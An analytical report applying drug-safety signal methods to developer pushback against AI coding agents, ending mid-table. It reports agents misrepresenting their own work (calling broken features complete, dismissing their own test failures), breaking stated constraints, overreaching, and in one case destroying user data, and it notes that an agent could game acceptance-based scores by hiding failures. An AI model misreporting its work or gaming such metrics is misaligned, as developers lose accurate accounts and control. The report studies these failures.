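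The original studies had a median of seven citations, but none of the citing papers evaluated the suspected reactions in detail. The second PubMed search found no confirmation of any of the 56. The suspected link between antiviral drugs and miscarriage came closest to being tested, when a later cohort study found no association between the drugs and adverse birth outcomes.

The 56 signals could still be real. Follow-up studies of some may still have been under way, and a regulator or manufacturer could have looked into others without publishing anything. But a doctor who reads one of these papers cannot tell whether the reaction is real. The same team had earlier followed up 63 published case reports, which describe suspected reactions in individual patients, and found that 52 had received no detailed evaluation after almost six years. Controlled studies later supported three of the 63. Case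 reports seem to have fared slightly better than the statistical signals, although they had longer to attract attention.

Follow-up research may not confirm a statistical signal. Early disproportionality analyses found an excess of reports of amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a fatal disease of the nerves that control movement, among people taking statins, which are some of the world's most widely used drugs. According to Hammad and colleagues, an FDA investigation and later epidemiological studies found no increase in risk.

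### READUS-PV

Poor reporting in the published analyses makes follow-up harder. Hammad and colleagues cite a review of 100 disproportionality studies in which 78 percent lacked clear definitions of the cases, the reactions or the comparison group, and 32 percent did not state the threshold for a signal. In a companion assessment, which Loke and colleagues cite, 40 percent were judged to use causal language in the abstract or conclusion. If readers don't know which reports were counted or what qualified as a signal, they cannot repeat the analysis or tell how many other analyses the researchers might have tried first.

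The READUS-PV guideline is meant to improve how disproportionality analyses are reported. Experts from universities, industry and regulators developed it through a modified Delphi process, giving their views over several rounds until they approached agreement. The resulting checklist sets out what authors should report about their methods and results so that readers can understand and reproduce the work.

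Hammad and colleagues welcome the checklist but say that it cannot remove the noise in the reports. An author can describe every step clearly and still lack a count of patients, medical histories for many of them, and a way to separate the drug's effect from the disease's. They also note that nobody has shown that the checklist reduces false positives, but they accept that reporting guidelines are not usually tested for this before release and that researchers can study the checklist's effects as authors adopt it.

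The critics are right that the data limit what the analyses can prove, but reporting the analyses properly is still useful. For example, a full description of the comparison group would let readers see that a signal for a diabetes drug came from comparing it with every other drug in the database. This would not correct the ratio, but it would make the likely error easier to find.

Hammad and colleagues also want regulators to lead a consortium with academia and industry that would set standards for validating signals and decide which aspects of signal detection researchers should share publicly. The standards could help with the problem that Loke and colleagues found. Limits on publication are harder to justify, since they would give manufacturers a say in which suspicions about their own products become public. Loke and colleagues instead propose more follow-up studies, which would cost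 more than a checklist but could settle whether the reactions are real.

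## How developer pushback is recorded and sorted into failure types

In drug safety, the person who sends in a report has already decided that something went wrong. Developers don't file such reports about coding agents, so researchers have to search session logs, decide which remarks count as objections, and work out what failure prompted each one. Two large datasets from 2026 were built this way, and their counts differ several-fold.

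### SWE-chat

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collects coding-agent sessions from public GitHub repositories whose developers have installed a tool from the company Entire. The tool saves each session and links it to the code the developer then committed to the project's history. The dataset keeps growing. The April 2026 release had 6,000 sessions from just over 200 repositories, and the September release has almost 18,000 from over 700.

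A language model gives each developer message one of four labels, using the conversation before the message as context. A correction redirects the agent ("I said X not Y"), a rejection refuses or reverses its work ("undo that"), and a failure report says the work is broken ("it's still crashing"). Everything else, such as "now add a login page", is non-pushback. Interruptions, in which the developer stops the agent partway through a turn, appear directly in the logs and don't need a classifier.

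In the September release, developers pushed back after 45.7 percent of prompts and interrupted 4.5 percent of turns. The April figures were 39 and 5 percent. Both releases give these rates only for Claude Code, Anthropic's agent, which supplied about 85 percent of the April data. Some 500 new repositories brought different developers and different work, so the rise in pushback doesn't show that agents got worse. Pushback depends heavily on the type of work. In April, developers pushed back after 75 percent of prompts about frontend code (the part of a program that users see), the highest rate among 20 topics.

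These labels record how the developer objected but little about what the agent did. "Undo that" could follow a deleted file, a misread request, or good work that the developer no longer wants. Ranking failure types therefore requires a second kind of label that records what the agent did.

### From a session to a labelled episode

In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) label 20,574 sessions from 1,639 repositories. They count misalignment episodes, each a breakdown between developer and agent that became visible when the developer pushed back. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 does the reading at every stage.

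The researchers first shorten long agent turns, to 5,000 characters in short sessions and as few as 500 in very long ones, but keep every developer message whole. The model reads the entire session at once, because an objection in turn 8 may make sense only alongside an instruction in turn 3. For each breakdown, it writes a record with a description, a confidence rating and quotations with turn numbers. The researchers instruct it to record only breaches of what the developer instructed or meant, and to leave out doubtful cases. After they dropped low-confidence records, 29,896 remained.

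In a second pass, the model sees only the record and its quotations, and judges whether the quotations support the claim. It kept 16,118 records, or 53.9 percent. It gave these reasons for rejecting the others:

| Reason for rejection | Share of rejected records |
|---|---|
| The agent may have done the work outside the visible log | 35.7% |
| The record claims a missed intention, but the developer corrected nothing | 19.6% |
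| The record criticises an unrequested action, but the developer did not | 15.0% |
| The session ended before the agent could finish | 13.0% |
| The claim depends on facts about the project that the log does not show | 8.7% |
| The record criticises the agent's manner, but the developer did not | 4.3% |
| The quotations contradict the description | 3.5% |
| The record mistakes shortened text for the agent's behaviour | 0.4% |

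In about 39 percent of the rejected records, the model flagged something to which the developer had not visibly objected. Some of these may be real failures, but they are not pushback. The most common reason for rejection excludes claims that an agent falsely said it had updated a file, so it probably removes more cases of misreporting than of faulty code from the dataset.

In the third pass, the model labels each surviving episode by symptom (what the agent did wrong), cause, cost and resolution. In one session, a developer asked an agent to recheck a task item by item. The agent replied that all ten parts were in place and the feature was complete. The developer then tried to add an IP address and got a database error about a missing column. The episode passed validation because the record includes quotes from all three turns and the error contradicts the agent's claim. The model labelled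 the symptom as inaccurate self-reporting, the cause as undetermined, the cost as effort and trust only, and the resolution as unknown.

Those last labels are typical. The model could not determine a cause for 27 percent of episodes or a resolution for 91 percent, and it classified 90.5 percent as causing the developer only extra effort or lost trust. Symptoms are the most useful labels for a ranking, and "failure type" refers to the symptom when this report discusses this dataset.

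### The seven failure types

Two researchers built the list of symptoms by reading 100 records, agreeing on a set of codes, and revising the codes over two more rounds. The list has seven types and a leftover category that covers 0.3 percent of episodes.

| Failure type | What the agent did | Share of episodes | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer constraint violation | Broke an instruction the developer had stated | 38.3% | Kept asking for confirmation after the developer told it not to |
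| Misread developer intent | Acted on a wrong reading of the request | 27.0% | Built endless scrolling when the developer expected page controls |
| Inaccurate self-reporting | Misreported the state of its own work | 22.6% | Called a feature complete when it failed in use |
| Faulty implementation | Wrote incorrect code | 17.8% | Added a test that expected the wrong year |
| Wrong project diagnosis | Misunderstood the code or the source of a problem | 11.6% | Blamed outdated settings for errors in the source files |
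| Self-initiated overreach | Went beyond what the developer asked for | 10.2% | Changed a slide's shape when asked why it was landscape |
| Operational execution error | Ran a malformed or misdirected command | 2.9% | Used one command shell's syntax in another |

The shares add up to more than 100 percent because 30 percent of episodes have two or more labels, much as one drug report can list several reactions. Misread intent also occurs in 39 percent of the overreach episodes. A broken constraint also occurs in 28 percent of the self-reporting episodes, usually because the agent said it had met a condition that it had not.

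These are all shares of the failures that developers objected to, and they vary over time and between code editors and the command line.

The failure types are far broader than MedDRA's preferred terms. Constraint violations make up 38.3 percent of all episodes, so an agent's observed-to-expected ratio for them cannot exceed about 2.6 (1 / 0.383), even if every complaint about that agent is a constraint violation. A single type also mixes trivial and serious events. Asking for an unwanted confirmation and destroying a company's user data can both be constraint violations.

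### How far the definition moves the count

Baumann and colleagues instruct their classifier to count a mid-task change of requirements or direction as a correction. One of their examples is "on second thought, skip the tests", which a developer might write even if the agent has done everything right. Tang and colleagues count an episode only if the agent has breached an instruction or an intention. They find 0.132 episodes per turn in code editors and 0.051 on the command line. SWE-chat consists of command-line sessions, and its 45.7 percent is about nine times Tang and colleagues' command-line figure.

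Changes of mind explain only part of that gap. Without the second pass, the command-line figure would be about 0.096, less than twice the figure with it. The extraction prompt is also limited to episodes that "materially impeded" progress, which excludes small corrections. The unit of counting differs too. If a developer complains four times about the same crash, SWE-chat has four failure reports, while Tang and colleagues may have one episode.

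A third definition gives a figure between these two. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) study false or unsupported claims that agents make about their own work. For comparison, they sorted 849 random developer messages from other SWE-chat sessions by emotion, using a language model whose labels they reviewed. The model labelled 152 (17.9 percent) as dissatisfied. Developers evidently make many corrections without sounding annoyed.

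| Source | What counts | Does a change of mind count? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baumann and colleagues | A correction, rejection or failure report | Yes | 45.7 per 100 prompts |
| Yang and colleagues | A message that expresses dissatisfaction | Only if the developer sounds dissatisfied | 17.9 per 100 messages |
| Tang and colleagues | A breach of an instruction or intention, with visible pushback | No | 5.1 episodes per 100 command-line turns |

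The three samples are not identical, but differences in the samples alone are unlikely to explain so wide a range.

A stricter rule can also reduce the count for a single failure type. Yang and colleagues took 1,221 episodes that Tang and colleagues had labelled as inaccurate self-reporting. They kept only the cases where they could find the original text, the developer challenged a claim about the work, and the agent then admitted or corrected the error. This left 297 cases, or 24 percent. The other labels were not necessarily wrong, because the rule also excludes cases where the agent never admitted its mistake. But an analyst who applied the rule only to self-reporting would rank that failure type much lower.

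Other researchers define pushback to suit their purposes. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) uses developers' reactions to train coding models, and treats a developer's change of mind as neutral if it shows no dissatisfaction. *SWE-WhatIf* (Kim, Wu and Kim, 2026) replays old sessions with new agents to test whether an agent that avoids the original mistakes does better, so it excludes requests for a next step and corrections based on information the agent could not have had. *SWE-Together* (2026), a benchmark with simulated users, gives a mild nudge one-fifth the weight of an explicit correction.

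For ranking failures, Tang and colleagues' definition is the better starting point, because a developer's change of mind is not a failure by the agent. A broader definition that counts such changes could bias an ROR, because some evidence suggests that it would not inflate every count in proportion. In the April release of SWE-chat, developers changed the goal during about 5 percent of "vibe coding" sessions, where the agent writes nearly all the committed code, and during 10 percent of other sessions. An agent that people use mainly for vibe coding would therefore receive fewer of these corrections and look more reliable than it is.

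### How accurate the labels are

To test their classifier, Baumann and colleagues had two people independently label 90 messages. The two agreed on 80 messages with four labels, and on 85 when they only had to separate pushback from non-pushback. After discussion, they settled on correct labels for 100 messages. GPT-5.4 matched 74 percent of these with four labels and 83 percent with two. Qwen 3.5 9B, a much smaller model, matched 67 and 79 percent, but the researchers chose it because sending the whole conversation with every message made GPT-5.4 expensive.

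The classifier's error rate was 21 percent, so the overall pushback rate of 45.7 percent is quite uncertain. If the 100 test messages are typical, the true rate could be anywhere from about 25 percent, if every error is a false alarm, to about 67 percent, if every error is a missed objection. The errors probably go both ways and partly cancel, but 100 messages are too few to measure the balance precisely. A better model should reduce this uncertainty, since people agreed with each other far more often than the classifier agreed with them.

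Tang and colleagues report that reviewers judged 93 percent of a sample of 200 validated records to be genuine episodes (a precision of 0.93). At that rate, roughly 1,100 of the 16,118 records would be false. It is less clear how many episodes the method misses, because reviewers scored its coverage of 30 sessions on a scale from 0 to 2, and the average of 1.77 cannot be converted into a percentage of episodes found.

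On a separate sample of 100 episodes, the model's symptom labels matched the researchers' agreed labels 84 percent of the time (95 percent interval, 76 to 90). The two researchers had matched each other only 79 percent of the time before they discussed their differences, so the boundaries between types are unclear. When Tang and colleagues had the model label each axis in a separate prompt instead of all axes together, its new symptom labels matched its old ones in only 75 percent of 500 episodes.

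One of their own examples of a constraint violation is hard to classify. An agent changed the settings of a cloud login system in a way that destroyed user data, and then nearly did it again. According to the record, the agent should have inferred that it must not do this, but the definition requires an instruction that the developer stated literally. "Faulty implementation" might fit at least the first change just as well.

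An overall accuracy of 84 percent also does not show how well the model labels each type. A sample of 100 episodes would contain about three operational execution errors, too few to estimate the model's accuracy on that type. Labelling mistakes also distort counts of rare types the most. Suppose two agents have 1,000 episodes each, with 30 execution errors for the first and 15 for the second, so the ROR is 2.0. If the model correctly labels 84 percent of these errors and wrongly adds 2 percent of the other episodes, the counts become about 45 and 32, with most of the second agent's 32 mislabelled, and the ROR falls to 1.4.

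Errors that affect both agents equally usually pull the ratio toward 1 like this, but unequal errors can push it either way. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) tested three language models as judges of code written by 35 versions of one coding agent. All three judges' error rates depended on which version wrote the code, even on the same task, and they accepted more failed work from the versions that succeeded more often. Labelling complaints is a different task from judging whether code works, but a labeller's errors may also differ between agents.

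Coding drug events is a narrower task than labelling developer pushback. The coder only has to match the reporter's words to a term, and an analyst who doubts the choice between two neighbouring terms can count them together at a higher level of MedDRA. With coding agents, the labeller must decide whether the developer objected and then infer what the agent did wrong, and the seven failure types have no levels above or below them. However, SWE-chat publishes its conversations, so outsiders can check the labels against the original words, which they cannot do with FAERS. Yang and colleagues used the published conversations to return to the original sessions.

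### Whose sessions are in the data

The two datasets overlap. Tang and colleagues took 5,785 of their sessions, or 28 percent, from SWE-chat. The other 14,789 come from SpecStory, a tool that saves chat histories as text files, which developers committed to public repositories between September 2024 and April 2026. If both studies find the same pattern on the command line, the overlap makes that weaker confirmation than the same result from two independent datasets.

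Everyone in the data used one of these logging tools and made the results public, so the sample leans toward early adopters and contains no private company code. About 16 percent of the sessions in the September release of SWE-chat come from the repository where Entire develops its own tool. The tool saves a log only when the developer commits code, so SWE-chat also misses many of the worst sessions, in which the developer gives up and throws everything away.

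Complaints also cluster within repositories. Tang and colleagues found that a session had a 52 percent chance of containing an episode if the previous session in the same repository had one, and a 34 percent chance if it didn't. The usual confidence interval for an ROR would therefore be too narrow, but an analyst could address this by resampling whole repositories instead of single episodes.

The most serious limit on a disproportionality analysis is that the data contain very few models or products to compare, and these take the place of drugs. SpecStory does not record which model the developer was using. SWE-chat does, but Claude models produced 94.9 percent of the responses in the part that Tang and colleagues used, so they did not compare models. Even if every complaint of some type concerned Claude, its observed-to-expected ratio would be only about 1.05. Comparing products, such as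 Cursor and Claude Code, is not much easier, because 44 percent of the sessions do not identify the agent, and in the rest one product is mostly used in editors and another on the command line. The data best support a comparison between editors and the command line.

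## Which failures draw pushback and which pass in silence

Even perfectly labelled pushback covers only the failures that reach the record. For that to happen, the developer must notice the failure, care enough to act, object in the chat instead of repairing the code by hand, and then save the session. The reporting probability is the product of the chances at these four steps, so modest differences between failure types multiply into a large one. With invented figures:

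| | Broken constraint | Small coding error |
|---|---|---|
| Developer notices | 80% | 50% |
| Cares enough to act | 90% | 60% |
| Objects in the chat | 90% | 40% |
| Saves the session | 85% | 85% |
| Reporting probability | 55% | 10% |

If each kind of failure happened 1,000 times, the record would contain about 551 broken constraints and 102 coding errors. Nobody has measured all four chances for coding agents, but there is some evidence about each step.

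### Noticing

Developers notice at once when a page won't load, but other failures look like finished work. *Confident and Wrong* (2026) describes "silent semantic failures", in which the agent submits a well-formed patch and nothing crashes, but the patch is wrong. The same model tended to produce the same wrong fix on every attempt, so a developer who ran the task twice might take the matching results as a sign that the fix was right.

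Passing tests can also hide a failure. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) examined insecure repairs in which the agent had left out a protection, written an inadequate one or introduced a new weakness. Neither the tests nor review by a language model was enough to catch them.

Some failures become visible only long after the mistake. In an example from *Failure as a Process* (2026), an agent tried to enter a project folder at step 2, got no output, and assumed it had succeeded. It then built a website in the wrong place. The first sign of trouble came at step 23, when a version-control command reported that the folder was not a repository.

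Agents seldom alert the developer to their own mistakes. *FeatureArc* (2026) tested agents on extending features in stages. In 94.9 percent of the stages that followed a failed one, the agent never noticed the earlier error. In 367 stages, the agent's own tests ended in failure, and in 321 of these the agent called the failure unrelated or pre-existing. A developer who relies on the agent's summary could easily accept that explanation.

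Data from SWE-chat suggest that security flaws seldom draw pushback. Baumann and colleagues ran an automated scanner on the code that developers committed. In sessions where the agent wrote nearly all of the code, the scanner flagged 0.47 new vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines, compared with 0.15 in sessions where the agent and the developer both contributed. Yet developers pushed back after roughly 46 percent of prompts in both kinds of session. The comparison is rough, because one rate is per line and the other per prompt, and a single scanner rule produced a third of the flags.

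Developers can also miss a danger shown on their screen. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests.

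The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful. Anthropic also published the result in support of automating approvals. The decline over a session is harder to dismiss, because people who see dozens of harmless requests probably stop reading them.

Anthropic reports that in ordinary use, people approve 97 percent of permission requests but reject 39 percent of the plans Claude Code proposes. Most commands are presumably safe, so inattention can't explain the whole gap. But if developers read plans more closely than commands, their objections will over-represent bad plans.

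### Silent failures in chatbot conversations

The best available data for estimating how many failures users never mention come from general chatbots. *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026) sampled 100,000 English ChatGPT conversations from WildChat, a public collection covering April 2023 to May 2024. Three language models first tagged each conversation for signs such as a factual error, a missed request or a user correction. Claude Opus 4.6 then read only a summary of the tags, not the conversation, and judged whether something had failed and whether the user had reacted.

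It found a failure in 62,557 conversations. In 79 percent of these, the user gave no overt sign of a problem, in 12 percent, the user reacted, and in 9 percent, the user reacted to one failure but missed another. In a typical invisible failure, the user accepted a confident wrong answer, got a plausible answer to a slightly different question, or simply left.

GPT-5.4 repeated the judging, and its results matched Opus's in 94 percent of cases. Both models worked from the same tags, so this match doesn't show that the tags were right. When both worked from the conversations directly, their results matched in 86 percent of cases.

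A bigger problem with the 79 percent is that 63 percent of the conversations contain only one user message. Someone who asks a question and never writes again leaves no record of objecting to the answer. In conversations with more than one user message, the invisible share was 50 percent. Potts and Sudhof report percentages that imply at least 73 percent of the invisible failures come from single-message conversations, even though they say that such conversations do not account for most of these failures.

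The 50 percent figure is therefore more relevant to coding agents. The median session in Tang and colleagues' data has five developer messages on the command line and three in code editors.

Potts and Sudhof had four more recent models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, answer the questions from 2,000 single-message conversations to see whether newer models fail in the same way. The measured failure rate fell from 41.7 percent to under 10 percent, and the great majority of the remaining failures were still invisible. The re-run is good evidence that models improved, but it can't show whether users would now object to failures, because no user saw the new answers.

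For coding agents, the share of failures that pass in silence could be well above or below 50 percent. Among the ten most common topics, software development had the strongest association with visible failure, probably because developers can run the code and watch it break. However, coding agents also produce more to check. A chatbot user usually has one answer to read, while Claude Code writes an average of 2,400 words per turn, according to Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), and few developers are likely to check all of them.

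### Fluent users object more

The silent share also depends heavily on who is using the AI. In *A paradox of AI fluency* (2026), Potts and Sudhof used a later and larger release of WildChat, and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 rate each user's skill with AI from minimal to high. They set aside two large groups of near-identical conversations, which left 20,969. Their percentages work out as follows:

| Per 100 conversations | Minimal fluency | High fluency |
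|---|---|---|
| With any failure | 24 | 64 |
| With a failure but no objection | 20.5 (85.6% of failures) | 14.1 (22.1% of failures) |
| With an objection to a failure | 3.5 | 49.9 |

The most fluent users had 2.7 times as many conversations with a measured failure, but 14 times as many in which they objected to one. Anyone who compared two products by counting complaints would therefore probably judge the one with more fluent users far too harshly.

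Fluent users seem to fail more often in large part because they attempt harder tasks. On a five-point scale of task complexity, the most fluent users averaged 3.1 and the least fluent 1.5. In a regression that controlled for complexity, conversation length and topic, each step up in fluency raised the odds of a conversation without failures by about 12 percent.

Task difficulty doesn't explain why fluent users object more. Among conversations with a failure, each step up in fluency doubled the odds that the failure was visible, while each extra point of complexity cut them by 37 percent. Fluent users might check the answers more closely, or they might be more willing to complain. We can't tell which from a transcript, because it contains no objection whether a user missed an error or noticed it and said nothing.

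The measurements also overlap, which probably exaggerates the pattern. Users get a higher fluency rating for refining their requests and a lower one for passive acceptance, so a user who objects is rated higher partly for objecting. Objections also help the judge detect failures, because the judge's tags include corrections and frustration. Some of the rise from 24 to 64 percent may therefore be failures that the judge would have missed without an objection. Each objection lengthens the conversation too, so adjusting for length removes part of the effect under study. The direction of the result is believable, but the exact percentages deserve little weight.

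Anthropic examined about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and found that an expert's prompt set off about 12 actions on average, compared with five for a novice's. On average, then, an expert's turn has more than twice as many chances for something to go wrong. Experts could therefore push back on a larger share of turns than novices even if they were no quicker to complain and their agents made no more mistakes per action.

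### Experience and automatic approval

Experience also changes where people object. McCain and colleagues at Anthropic compared new and experienced users of Claude Code in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users let it run without manual approval in about 20 percent of sessions, while people with around 750 sessions did so in over 40 percent. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with about 5 percent for new users.

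Experienced users' more frequent interruptions don't necessarily mean that they run into more failures. Anthropic's explanation is that a new user who approves steps one at a time can stop a bad command by refusing it, so rarely needs to interrupt. A user who approves everything automatically has to interrupt while the agent is working. If an analyst counts interruptions but not refused permissions, the second user will appear to object more, even if both stop the same number of bad commands.

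Many interruptions don't involve a failure. The Decoder reports that in 19 percent of interruptions, users had already got enough help, wanted to take the next step themselves, or had changed their requirements. In another 32 percent, users supplied missing technical context or corrections, and in 17 percent they interrupted because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much.

On August 14, 2026, developers' opportunities to object changed again when Anthropic began making automatic approval the default for new Claude Code sessions on several of its plans. An automated check now reviews each action, and developers see far fewer permission requests. A rise in interruptions after that date could come from the new setting alone, so analysts comparing the months before and after it should first separate sessions by approval mode.

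### Fixing it by hand

A developer who notices a problem may find it quicker to fix than to describe, and the chat then has no record of it. Baumann and colleagues can see part of what is missing by comparing the code the agent wrote with the code the developer committed. In the sessions where they could match the two, developers deleted 29.8 percent of the agent's lines before committing. The researchers checked 100 of these deletions by hand, and in 92 of them the code did not reappear in the commit in any form.

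A deletion doesn't prove a failure, since the deleted code may have been a temporary script. The developer may also have complained about the code in the chat. But developers clearly discard a lot of agent-written code, and they don't have to explain why.

Some types of failure go unrecorded more often than others. Tang and colleagues warn that their data cover broken constraints and overreach more completely than small coding errors, which a developer can fix in the editor without comment. This seems right for broken constraints, because a developer who has already given an instruction can repeat it, but it is less certain for overreach. Where the log showed how an episode was resolved, the developer had taken over in 13.3 percent of overreach cases, compared with 5.5 percent of all cases. The researchers suggest that clicking "undo" is easier than explaining what to reverse. Developers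 who click it without saying so never appear in these figures.

Operational execution errors can also pass without pushback because the agent fixes them before the developer reads the output, which usually leaves nothing to object to. A malformed command usually produces an error message, which the agent can read and act on. The agent corrected itself in 20.2 percent of the execution errors with a visible resolution, compared with 3.0 percent for all types. These percentages are based on few cases, since only about 45 episodes of any type ended in self-correction.

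If developers object to some types of failure more readily than others, the order of the failure types could easily change. Constraint violations appear in a little more than twice as many episodes as faulty implementation. If developers were also a little more than twice as likely to object to a constraint violation, the two failures would be equally common. If the difference were any larger, faulty implementation would be more common. The invented table at the start of this section uses a fivefold difference, which no published measurement rules out.

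This bias cancels in a reporting odds ratio if it is the same in both groups, but it may well differ between code editors and the command line. In an editor, the file is already open, so a developer can correct a wrong variable name in seconds. On the command line, asking the agent to do it may be easier. More small coding errors would then go unreported in editors, and the ratio for these errors in editors would be too low. Van der Heijden and colleagues described this kind of combination effect for drugs.

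### Sessions that leave no record

The last loss happens after the developer has objected, when an abandoned session never reaches SWE-chat. Baumann and colleagues warn that this probably makes agents look more successful than they are, and they calculate how large the effect could be. The saved sessions have an average success rating of 73.2 out of 100. If a share *a* of all sessions went missing this way and each deserved a zero, the true average would be:

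true average = 73.2 × (1 − a)

Scoring missing sessions as zero gives 65.9 if 10 percent of sessions are missing, 58.6 if 20 percent are, and 51.2 if 30 percent are. These percentages are assumptions. Zero is also a harsh score, since a developer can learn something useful from a failed attempt.

Anthropic has some direct evidence on abandonment because it can analyse sessions even when nobody commits the code. It calls a session abandoned if the work failed and the agent wrote no code at all. Among sessions that ran into trouble, 19 percent of novices' sessions were abandoned, compared with 5 to 7 percent for everyone else. These are shares of troubled sessions only, so they can't replace *a* in the formula. They do suggest that a dataset of committed work misses novices' failures more often than experts'. Novices may therefore be under-represented both because they object less and because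 more of their failed sessions are missing from the dataset.

The missing sessions probably also contain a different mix of failures. Baumann and colleagues read the 50 saved sessions with the lowest success ratings. Most often, the user had interrupted and ended the session before the agent delivered anything useful, or the agent had done work unrelated to the request. Developers have little reason to commit anything after such complete failures, so many similar sessions are probably missing.

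The two logging tools may lose different sessions. A developer could commit SpecStory's chat files even after throwing away the agent's code. SpecStory supplies all the editor sessions and SWE-chat supplies many of the command-line ones, so a difference between editors and the command line could partly reflect how the tools save their logs. Tang and colleagues checked for this by comparing editor and command-line sessions within SpecStory alone. The main differences kept the same direction but changed in size.

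### Counting silence as acceptance

Some measures treat a lack of pushback as evidence of good work. In Stanford's measurement database, the entry for Baumann and colleagues' SWE-chat data scores each prompt 1 if the developer accepted the agent's answer and 0 if the next message pushed back. The agent therefore scores a 1 when a developer misses a security flaw, or notices a bug and fixes it by hand instead of objecting.

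Suppose agents are scored by the share of prompts that draw no objection. One agent fails on 30 of 100 prompts and its developers object to 24 of the failures, so it scores 76 percent. A second agent fails on 50 of 100 prompts, but its mistakes are harder to spot and developers object to only 15, so it scores 85 percent. The second agent ranks higher although it fails more often. An agent trained to raise this score could do so by making its failures less noticeable.

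Under the same rule, chatbot conversations with the least fluent users would have an acceptance rate of 96.5 percent, although the judge found failures in 24 percent of them. According to the database's own description, its data are observational and only one system answered each prompt, so differences in the scores may come from the developers and their tasks as much as from the agents.

Treating silence as unknown would be safer. Anthropic similarly counts a session as a verified success only if a model rates the user as successful and there is also firm evidence, such as passing tests, a matching commit or the user's explicit approval. For users with at least intermediate expertise, 28 to 33 percent of sessions meet this standard, while the model rates 91 to 92 percent as at least partly successful. An analyst of pushback could report separate shares for prompts where the developer objected,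 where something confirmed that the work was right, and where neither happened.

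## Waves of complaints about coding agents and what investigations found

Session logs include the prompts that drew no objection, so an analyst can calculate what share of all prompts led to pushback. Most public complaints about coding agents come without a total number of prompts, which makes them more like spontaneous drug reports than pushback in logs is. Developers post on forums, open issues on GitHub, or report a problem to the vendor with a command such as Claude Code's /feedback, but someone who had an uneventful day usually does none of these things.

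The lack of a figure for total use mattered in spring 2026, when complaints about Claude Code spread while demand for it was also growing fast. *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $30 billion in April. Revenue is a poor substitute for a count of coding sessions, but *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026) says the company had not released subscriber or active-user numbers. If use had tripled and nothing else had changed, complaints would have tripled too. Only Anthropic had the records to check whether this had happened.

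### Three changes to Claude Code

The complaints did have real causes. On April 23, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026) traced them to three changes in the software around the models:

| Change | Dates | Symptoms | Models affected | Version with the fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort | March 4 to April 7 | Claude seemed less intelligent | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | 2.1.94 |
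| Repeated deletion of earlier reasoning | March 26 to April 10 | Forgetfulness, repetition, odd choices of tool | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | 2.1.101 |
| Instruction to write less | April 16 to April 20 | Worse code | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 | 2.1.116 |

Reasoning effort controls how long the model thinks before it acts. Anthropic lowered the default from high to medium because long thinking sometimes made the screen appear frozen. It told users in a dialog, and most of them kept the new default. Anthropic restored the high default for business and API customers, according to the April 7 entry in its *Changelog*. The entry doesn't mention individual subscribers, who may have stayed on medium for longer.

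The second change was a bug. Claude's earlier reasoning normally stays in the conversation so that the reasons for each edit are available on later turns. Anthropic meant to clear old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. Instead, the software cleared it again on every later turn. Anthropic believes the repeated clearing also explains why some users reached their usage limits unusually fast.

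The third change was an instruction limiting Claude to 25 words between actions and, for most tasks, 100 words in its final answer. Weeks of internal testing had found no problem with it.

Anthropic began investigating complaints in early March, but at first it had trouble telling them apart from normal variation in feedback. Its staff did not initially reproduce the problems in their own use or in tests. Two unrelated experiments helped hide the reasoning bug, and one of them suppressed it in most command-line sessions. Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

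Anthropic later thanked the people who had used /feedback or posted reproducible examples, and said they "ultimately allowed us to identify and fix these problems". That credit seems fair for the first two changes. The evidence against the third came from a controlled test, in which engineers removed lines from Claude's instructions and ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3 percent drop. Complaints had prompted the investigation but hadn't identified that instruction.

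### How the publicity grew

On April 2, Stella Laurenzo, a senior director in the chipmaker AMD's AI group, posted on GitHub an analysis of 6,852 of her session files. She argued that Claude had been reasoning less since February and had begun editing code before reading enough of it. According to VentureBeat (2026), a widely shared post on April 7 claimed that someone had measured a 67 percent drop, and screenshots of Laurenzo's analysis went viral on April 11.

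On April 12, the company BridgeMind announced that Opus 4.6 had fallen from 83.3 to 68.3 percent on its benchmark. An outside researcher pointed out that the first run had 6 tasks and the second had 30. On the 6 tasks in both runs, the score fell only from 87.6 to 85.4 percent.

Laurenzo's analysis is harder to dismiss, but its starting date is earlier than the first of Anthropic's three changes, which came in March. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, replied in the Hacker News thread *Issue: Claude Code is unusable for complex engineering tasks*. He said that a February update had stopped saving Claude's reasoning in users' transcripts without changing the reasoning itself, so an analysis of those transcripts could wrongly conclude that Claude was reasoning less. He also said that since February 9 the model had decided for itself how long to think, which could have caused a real change.

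The thread also contains what looks like stimulated reporting. Laurenzo had shared a script that searched for phrases she considered signs of shallow reasoning. One developer said he had thought he was losing his mind, then ran a similar search on 80 of his own sessions and urged others to do the same. Such searches can also uncover real failures that nobody had reported.

Another developer compared his last seven days of messages with the previous 21 and found 2.1 times as many expletives per message. "Either the model has degraded, or my patience has," he wrote. Counting expletives per message removes the effect of heavier use, but it doesn't show which explanation is right.

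Much of the publicity came late. By April 11, Anthropic had fixed the reasoning bug and restored high effort for many customers, and had not yet added the instruction to write less. A daily count of public complaints might therefore have peaked when Claude Code was working better than it had in weeks.

### What a table of versions and complaints could have shown

An analyst could have treated each period between changes as a drug and each type of complaint as an event. In this invented example, the analyst compares the weeks before the reasoning bug with the first 12 days after it:

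| Complaint (invented counts) | March 4–25 | March 26–April 6 | ROR, later against earlier (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
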